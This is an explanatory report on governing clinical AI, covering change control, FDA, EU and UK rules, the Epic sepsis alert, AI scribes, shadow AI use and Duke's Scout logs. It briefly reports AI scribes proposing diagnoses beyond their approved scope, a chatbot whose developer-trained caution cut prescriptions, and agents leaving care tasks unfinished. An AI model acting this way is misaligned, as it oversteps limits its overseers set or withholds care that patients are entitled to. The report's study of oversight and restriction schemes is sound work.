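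Duke is adding a flag to its incident form so staff can mark when an AI was involved, and has opened an inbox for problems that aren't safety incidents. Clinicians who understand AI help to investigate. MedStar Health, another US hospital group, has a similar option on its form, but its human-factors director, Raj Ratwani, called this "a weak solution" because staff often won't realize that an AI caused a problem. MedStar plans to test its AI tools repeatedly, using an approach modeled on the Leapfrog test, in which hospitals enter simulated orders to see whether their prescribing software catches the dangerous ones.

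Repeated tests should find more failures than a tick box does, but only those that somebody thought to test for. A clinic can also start from its own list of patients. The lisinopril service, for example, knows whose prescriptions its AI renewed, so it could compare that list every week with hospital admissions and new potassium results, where patients consent and the hospitals share data. Liu and Liu add that a clinic should be able to restrict the AI when it sees a worrying pattern, without first proving that the AI was the cause. This is sensible because proof may take months, during which the AI would still be treating patients.

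Official reporting is too slow to replace such a rule. The European Commission has proposed giving device makers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. At 200 requests a week, the lisinopril service would handle about 430 requests in the extra 15 days.

### Why a small change can make a new system

A safety case covers only the version that was tested, so the clinic has to know what counts as a new version. Xu and colleagues say any change to the model, prompt, knowledge base or rules should create a new version, and that developers should identify everything that depends on the changed part before release.

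Even a prompt change warrants this scrutiny, because one added sentence telling the AI to keep interviews short could stop it from asking a follow-up question about fainting. A new model can request help far less often than its predecessor, as one Gemini model did in the oncology test. A better data source can also cause problems. Connecting the hospital record would give the AI the missing potassium results, but also duplicate tests and out-of-date allergy lists that the old version never had to interpret.

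Changes that the language model's supplier makes are harder to control. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that US quality rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, whereas generative AI may drift without a separate design change. Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed test every night to catch unannounced updates. This costs little and is worth doing, but it can't detect changes in the patient population because the test cases never change. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates is also necessary.

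### A change procedure

Suppose the lisinopril service wants to replace its language model with a newer one.

1. **Classify the change.** The class should depend on what the change could do to a patient, not on how much code it touches. A new logo can't affect a decision. A new model or prompt can change decisions inside the boundary, and a new drug changes the boundary itself. Someone outside the development team should confirm the class, because developers have a reason to call a change minor.
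2. **Rerun the affected tests.** A new model affects the accuracy tests, the planted unsafe requests and the reviewers' detection test, since its mistakes may be harder to spot. The team should compare the versions case by case. If the old model got 10 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 8 wrong, that looks like progress, but six of the eight could be dangerous errors that the old model never made.
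3. **Update the safety case.** The clinic names the new version, removes evidence that no longer applies and records who accepted the remaining risk.
4. **Release to a few patients.** The new version first runs silently beside the old one, then handles perhaps 5% of requests. That is only ten a week. After ten weeks without harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, so a small release catches gross faults and little else.
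5. **Keep a way back.** The old version must stay ready to run, with a written rule for when to return to it. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the way back is the clinic's physicians, who need enough free time. As after any stop, staff also have to review the renewals already issued.

The procedure should be quicker for changes that only restrict the AI. A clinic that discovers a dangerous interaction should be able to take a drug off the list the same day, hand those patients to a physician and do the paperwork afterwards.

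### Approving changes in advance

Reviewing every update would overwhelm a regulator. In the US, a predetermined change control plan lets a maker get planned changes authorised along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into a description of the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a maker might plan to retrain an eye-screening AI on images from a new camera and specify the test the retrained version must pass. If it passes, the maker can release the update without a new submission.

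The plan covers only the changes it describes, which must stay within the device's intended use, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). New types of input and compatibility with other equipment can qualify, but there is little room to change the patients or conditions the device is for, as Baumhardt explained in *Small Change* (2025), which discussed an earlier version of the guidance. A service the FDA has never authorised can't use such a plan.

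Plans that describe changes in advance suit generative AI less well, because a maker can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The maker could still choose the tests in advance. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper treats these plans as one option, and its other options range from keeping internal records to seeking approval before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500 comments with competing views.

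The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would add a similar plan to EU device law. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify devices, would sort changes into those that need no notice, those that need notice and those that need approval. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that a maker could also agree a change control plan with its notified body and then make the planned changes without notice. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but makers can't rely on it until it becomes law. Gleiss Lutz reports that medical devices will stay fully under the AI Act because EU lawmakers rejected a plan in May 2026 to exempt them from most of it.

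Britain has no equivalent scheme in force. In 2023 its device regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five non-binding guiding principles for these plans. British and US officials were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Widening the boundary on purpose

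A clinic with a good record will want its AI to do more. Suppose the AI renews prescriptions for tablets and the clinic wants to add insulin. Insulin pens come in different strengths, patients can inject wrongly or store the drug badly, and a dose that was right last month can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar after a change in diet. Ten thousand safe tablet renewals provide almost no evidence about these hazards. The clinic would need to do a new hazard analysis, require new inputs such as recent glucose readings, and start insulin renewals at the first release stage.

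Relaxing a cautious escalation rule looks like a smaller step, because the drugs and patients stay the same. But the cases it newly approves are the ones the AI used to find doubtful. In Doctronic's early results, the AI escalated 28% of requests and physicians thought 31% of those escalations unnecessary. In 1,000 requests, that makes about 87 unnecessary escalations and 193 appropriate ones. Suppose a relaxed rule approves half of the unnecessary group and also lets through 5% of the appropriate one:

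| | Requests | Physicians would endorse | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old approvals | 720 | 698 | 97% |
| Newly approved | 53 | 43 | 81% |
| All approvals under the new rule | 773 | 741 | 96% |

Almost one in five of the new approvals should have gone to a physician, but the overall agreement rate falls by only one percentage point, so the clinic has to judge the newly approved cases separately. It can log what the relaxed rule would do while physicians still handle those cases. To show that fewer than 1% of the new approvals are wrong, the clinic would need about 300 of them without an error, which would take roughly 5,700 requests.

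### Authority over one patient

The controls described so far apply to the whole service. In a proposal published on 19 November 2026, Liu and Liu argue that an AI caring for someone over months can also lose its justification for acting on that patient, even if the software hasn't changed. A series of individually reasonable actions can together leave the patient in danger.

One example is a patient on warfarin, an anti-clotting drug that needs regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test is due. Following an approved protocol, the AI postpones the test briefly, continues the dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. But closing the task deletes the only reminder, and nobody is now responsible for making sure the test happens.

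Liu and Liu's central idea is the "recovery margin", the remaining opportunity to correct the patient's care. It has three parts: whether the patient's body can still respond to correction, whether staff can reach and treat the patient in time, and whether they have enough reliable information to know what to do. A good score on one part can't make up for a dangerous gap in another.

The AI loses some of its authority before this margin runs out. If the clinic needs up to two days to reach the traveller, two to get a blood test and one to review it, it should restrict the AI at least five days before the latest safe date for the test. Separate software, which the AI can't alter, tracks the unfinished test and applies the restriction. The AI may still contact the patient and make recommendations, but it can't postpone the test again or change the dose. The restriction alone is not a reason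 for the patient to stop taking warfarin.

The case then goes to a clinician, or to a backup if the first doesn't respond. The clinician has to understand what has happened so far and accept responsibility for the unfinished test, not just acknowledge the alert. The AI gets its authority back only if a human renews it for a stated purpose and period. An emergency skips these steps and goes straight to urgent care.

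A trajectory safety case is the argument that these arrangements work. It covers when the AI's authority shrinks or ends, the record of its actions and unfinished tasks, the people and systems that can rescue the patient, and ongoing evidence from tests and monitoring. Liu and Liu want the health system to own the safety case because rescue depends on local staff and services. If the AI hands over more cases than staff can take, the health system should narrow the AI's authority or add staff rather than silence the alerts.

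This creates a problem for places with few doctors. A rural clinic with slow laboratory results is less able to rescue patients, so it has more reason to restrict the AI, but its patients may have no other care. Liu and Liu say the clinic should compare a restriction with the care patients would realistically get, and strengthen the rescue service where it can.

The proposal rests on argument and on research in related fields, such as how drivers take back control from automated cars. No one has tested the whole arrangement with patients. The benchmarks that Liu and Liu cite make the problem plausible. In one, the best AI completed 46% of 100 long tasks in simulated health records. In another, AIs completed 93–100% of their tasks but scored only 32–88% on the quality of their triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). Neither benchmark tests whether work an AI leaves unfinished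 in one episode of care endangers a patient in the next.

Something much simpler, such as a list of overdue tests with a named nurse responsible for each, might prevent most of the harm in the warfarin example. Liu and Liu accept that their scheme has to work better than existing safeguards, and that it could produce too many alerts or teach clinicians to approve renewals of authority by habit. They suggest starting with simulated warfarin cases and interrupting the AI at random to see whether a clinician can take over. The system would then run silently before it gets limited authority over real patients.

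## Recognising improvised use and bringing it inside a boundary

The change procedure for the lisinopril service begins when somebody proposes a change, but a lot of clinical AI spreads without a proposal. A doctor tries a tool on a new kind of patient, likes the result and tells a colleague. The tool ends up being used outside its operating boundary, or with no boundary at all if none was ever set.

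### How use spreads without a decision

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that suggests an antibiotic for women with simple bladder infections. The hospital expects doctors to check each suggestion against the patient's record. Within a year, use could grow in five ways:

| What changes | Example | Sign in the logs or on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Doctors use it for men and pregnant women | The logs contain groups that were absent from the test data |
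| Tasks | Doctors ask it about chest infections | Requests name conditions the hospital never tested |
| Users | Nurses borrow a doctor's login | An account is active when its owner is off duty |
| Weight of the advice | The order form opens with the AI's choice filled in | Orders that match the suggestion jump in the week the form changed |
| Depth of review | Doctors approve at a glance | Median approval time falls from 50 seconds to 6, and nobody opens the kidney results |

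Each step makes sense to the person taking it. A man with a bladder infection also needs treatment, and the doctor on duty at 3 a.m. may have nobody to ask. But a drug that clears a simple bladder infection may not reach an infected prostate, and doctors generally avoid trimethoprim, a common choice for bladder infections, in early pregnancy.

As in the cancer-screening example, a low average error rate can hide harm to one group. If the tool is wrong for 1% of the women it was tested on and 10% of everyone else, and everyone else comes to make up a fifth of the patients it is used on, the overall error rate is still only 2.8%, but 20 of every 28 errors affect patients from the untested group.

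Growing reliance on a tool is harder to detect than its use for new patients or tasks, because the same doctor still approves the same kind of suggestion. A high acceptance rate may only mean that the tool is good. It helps to ask staff what they would do if the tool stopped working tonight. If it recommends antibiotics, for example, and nobody can say who would choose them without it, its advice has become the default.

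### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, which supplies electronic records systems to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

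In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external test of Epic's sepsis model covering 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% in this test. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model caught 22 of them, missed 44 and raised false alarms in another 159 stays.

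Elsewhere, outside tests of the original model found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from Epic's or Michigan's figures how well the alert would work on its own wards. One possible cause of the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have given them no new information.

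This did not require any staff to misuse the alert. Hospitals that had not tested it locally had let it influence care based on evidence produced by others, and the Michigan results came three years after the alert was released.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems:

| | Original | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
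| Local training | None | On each site's past patients |
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed a cut-off score of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's cut-off could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

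The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the alert catches. It leaves out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because version 2 gives no usable score for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of cases, so the alert caught only about 42% of all cases.

Alerts can still help. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also describes a study of a different system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the patients or the clinicians, because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

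Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 health organisations still ran the original. If a hospital never decided to trust the original, it may not have decided to replace it either.

### Note-takers that began to advise

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes it up. *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a report that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use one. Transcription needs little clinical judgement, but the language model behind a scribe can also suggest a diagnosis, and a supplier can turn on this feature with an update.

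Regulators in Britain and Australia put the limit in nearly the same place. The table combines examples from the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) and from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, or TGA:

| What the note-taker does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises the conversation | No |
| Suggests a clinical code for a condition the doctor named | No |
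| Suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned | Yes |
| Decides which tests are needed and orders them without a clinician | Yes |

Improvised use may not change how a doctor operates the system, so the first sign is often a plan in the notes that includes a test neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned. A hospital can look for this by comparing a sample of notes with the consultation recordings that patients have agreed to let it keep.

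In 2025 the TGA found that users reported AI scribes "frequently" proposing diagnoses or treatments beyond the clinician's own, according to RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*. In 2026 senior TGA official Tracey Duffy named scope creep and missing monitoring controls among the problems and announced action against suppliers, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*.

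The outcome in October was that eight of the 12 most widely used scribes had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more information and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). Many had started as transcription and paperwork tools. Doctors were using clinical functions whose makers may not have considered the rules for them, though this doesn't show that the eight harmed anyone. The TGA had identified about 100 suppliers, and 60 of them didn't answer its voluntary survey.

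England had a similar problem. In June 2025 a national NHS official wrote to hospitals and general practices, telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of non-compliant note-takers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). The official added that local organisations or individual clinicians would be liable for using them. Some of these products were already in wide use as free trials, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. A free trial needs no purchase order, so it can easily bypass a hospital's purchasing checks.

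In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA expect AI note-takers to support ordering medicines and tests in future. They tell boards to have a process for reviewing new functions and to secure contract rights that apply when the supplier updates the model. Without such a process, a routine update to a hospital's note-taking software could add the ability to order blood tests before the hospital has reviewed it.

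### Chatbots that nobody installed

Clinicians can also use AI that their employer didn't provide. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and medical students at an academic medical centre in Arizona, where the only approved AI tool wrote clinical notes. Of 44 people who answered, 43 had used other AI tools for work in the past six months. Twenty-eight had used a tool for clinical decisions or diagnosis.

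The 98% figure is almost useless as an estimate, because only 2.2% of about 2,000 people responded and keen users were probably more likely to do so. The survey still shows that at least 43 people at one institution were using unapproved AI, some of them for diagnosis. Sky News' *One in four GPs using AI at work* (2025) reported a survey of 1,005 UK general practitioners in which one in four used AI at work. That survey is older and also counted approved tools, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

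Staff may also hide their use of AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global survey of 48,000 people in all kinds of work, in which 44% admitted using AI against their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. A hospital that asks its staff to list their AI tools should expect an incomplete list.

### What Duke's logs show

Duke University's health system has much better data because it built its own tool, Scout, which searches one patient's record, answers a question and links each claim to its source. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 11 months of Scout logs, covering 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks, in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*.

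Scout was a planned deployment, but some of its growth was informal. Duke tested it in a randomised trial, where it cut the time for a task by 38%, and later required a short course before access. Access kept expanding during the security review from January to April 2026, and from April to early July it spread mainly by word of mouth. These users joined under a research protocol, with consent and training, so Duke at least knew who they were.

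The range of tasks also grew. Scout's stated purpose excludes diagnosing and recommending treatment, but in 14.7% of tasks users asked it to "evaluate or derive" something, a category that includes calculations, disease stages, risk assessments and recommendations. At least 7,000 of these 11,794 tasks concerned direct patient care, even excluding every task with an unclear purpose. The logs don't show how many were requests for a recommendation or whether Scout gave one. Reviewers could look first at registered nurses' tasks, 43% of which fell into this category.

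Users can save an instruction and reuse it on other patients. By August they had saved 752 and run them 15,322 times, but only two had completed approval for the whole health system. Duke asks for more evidence as an instruction reaches more people:

| Users | Evidence Duke requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every answer |
| About 1–5, in a trial | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
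| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, and a central review |
| Everyone eligible | Formal approval and continuing automated checks |

It is sensible to require more evidence as more people use an instruction, but the early tests are small. An instruction that succeeds in five cases out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time, and one that succeeds in 30 out of 30 could fail almost 10% of the time. Safety at these stages therefore depends on users noticing mistakes.

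In April 2026, clinicians evaluating an instruction that drafted discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only a reviewer who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, then extended the fix to all of Scout. Because the instruction was under formal evaluation, no wrong dose reached a patient's record, but a doctor who had written it privately might not have noticed the error.

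The central team can also shift a boundary. To save money, it replaced the one-click search of a patient's whole history with one that covers two years. Almost a third of tasks in May had used the whole-history search. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but a drug reaction described only in a note from 2019 is now easier to miss. Yeh and colleagues report the savings but don't report what the shorter searches missed.

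### Bounded and improvised use compared

| Question | Bounded design | Improvised deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the limits? | Named people, in writing, before the first patient | The supplier's marketing, or each user |
| What enforces them? | Software that blocks the AI or hands over, and regular checks of the logs | Memory, goodwill and warnings on the screen |
| What evidence exists? | Tests of this version on this task and similar patients | The supplier's figures, or a lack of complaints |
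| Who decides on growth? | A named person, on new evidence | Nobody; it follows updates and word of mouth |
| Who can stop it? | Any duty physician, with a plan for the patients affected | Often unclear; users can stop only themselves |

Real deployments can fall between the two columns. Scout has thorough logs and staged approval, but hundreds of its saved instructions rely on one user's judgement. Version 2 of the sepsis alert trains on local patients, but a hospital may not have checked the result.

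A deployment can also have every item in the middle column on paper but operate as the right-hand column describes. England already had rules on note-takers while non-compliant products were spreading through free trials. A supplier can print "not for diagnosis" on a product that offers diagnoses, although neither the MHRA nor the TGA accepts such a disclaimer if the product's features or marketing contradict it.

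The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the MHRA's guidance gives too much weight to the maker's stated purpose. Two of the MHRA's examples are note-takers with identical functions, but only the one whose maker claims it guides diagnosis counts as a device. The college also argues that summarising involves judgement, because the software chooses what to include. I think this argument is strong, because if a summary omits the patient's remark about fainting, the next doctor may make a different decision even though the AI recommended nothing.

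Valley Health System in New Jersey makes vendors complete a detailed questionnaire before an internal task force assesses the risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*. The questionnaire is a good start, but the answers come from the company selling the tool. Someone should also test the boundary by making a forbidden request on an ordinary ward computer to see whether it is blocked. If the logs contain no refusals in a year of heavy use, probably nothing is enforcing the limits.

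### What improvisation gets right

Clinicians who use a tool informally find applications that a committee would miss. Duke's users wrote 46,485 different instructions across more than 20 specialties, and Yeh and colleagues argue that clinicians should stay free to write them. When Duke restricted that freedom, people developed their instructions in personal documents, where nobody could check them. Yeh and colleagues conclude that tracing every use may matter more than controlling who writes the instructions. Their evidence supports this for a tool that reads records and leaves decisions to a clinician, but not for an AI that prescribes, because a trace only helps to find the patient after the prescription has gone out.

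Strict limits also have drawbacks for patients. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that offered patients access to a chatbot. Only 17% took up the offer. Among those who used it because of the offer, the share who received any prescription fell by 27 percentage points, testing rose by 16 points and return visits within two weeks fell by 7 points. Other patients of the same physicians saw no such change, so the effects did not spread to people without access. It is less clear whether fewer prescriptions and more tests made anyone healthier. The paper attributes the pattern to caution that developers had trained into the chatbot and that no health system had chosen.

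The case for access is strongest where the alternative is no care. If a person with no doctor asks a chatbot about chest pain and is told to call an ambulance, they have benefited from a service that no hospital approved.

Rules can also turn out stricter than necessary. In 2025 NHS England required any AI note-taker that writes summaries to be registered as at least the lowest class of medical device. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that products which only transcribe and summarise aren't medical devices. A practice that followed the 2025 rule may have done an extra year of typing because its note-taker lacked a registration that is no longer required, though the practice also had data protection and clinical safety checks to complete.

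These are good reasons to make small experiments easy, but they don't justify leaving an experiment unrecorded once it affects patients. Even if it succeeds, others can't learn from it without a record. A hospital could let any clinician try a tool on invented cases the same day, and promise to decide within two weeks whether it can be used with real patients.

### How to repair an improvised deployment

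Suppose the hospital with the antibiotic tool discovers what has happened. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Make an inventory.** Combine network logs, purchase records, free trials, features that arrived in updates, and conversations with staff on every shift. Logs miss personal phones and staff may hide their use, so promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer. For each use, record the patients, the task, the users and what happens if nobody checks the answer.
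2. **Set interim limits.** On the same day, stop the uses that could cause serious harm. If night doctors have come to depend on the tool, give them a pharmacist to call. With a note-taker, the hospital may be able to switch off suggestions and keep transcription. Every interim limit needs an end date, after which the use stops unless someone has approved it.
3. **Write the boundary.** Start from what staff actually do, not from the brochure, and fill in the same parts as for a new system. Some habits will turn out to be impossible to describe precisely, which is a reason to end them.
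4. **Find the evidence gap.** For each use, list what the hospital would need to know and what it already knows. Six months without a complaint counts for very little. Clinicians should recheck a sample of past cases against the full record, and every case in the most dangerous groups. They also have to contact any patient who may still be at risk.
5. **Approve, restrict or withdraw.** Decide on each use separately, because one tool may be safe for some patients and dangerous for others. The doctor who introduced the tool should give evidence but not make the decision.

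The invented hospital's results might look like this:

| Use | Cases last month | What the recheck found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with simple bladder infections | 290 | No dangerous choice in 300 past cases | Approve, with a doctor checking each suggestion |
| Men | 70 | Too few confirmed diagnoses to judge | Restrict to silent running while doctors choose |
| Pregnant women | 25 | Two unsafe suggestions | Withdraw, and block these cases in software |
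| Chest infections | 15 | No test of this task exists | Withdraw |

The 300 clean cases suggest that fewer than 1% of choices in the first group are dangerous, if the sample was random. That is enough evidence to keep using the tool with a doctor's review, but not to let it prescribe alone. An approved use then goes through the release stages like any new system, and the months of informal use don't count towards passing its gates.

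Withdrawal leaves the original need in place. In interviews about critical infrastructure, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found that informal AI use continued even after employers provided approved tools. The hospital should therefore repeat the inventory after a month and ask the night doctors how they now choose antibiotics for pregnant patients. If they use a public chatbot on a personal phone, the withdrawal has moved the hazard somewhere the hospital has no logs.
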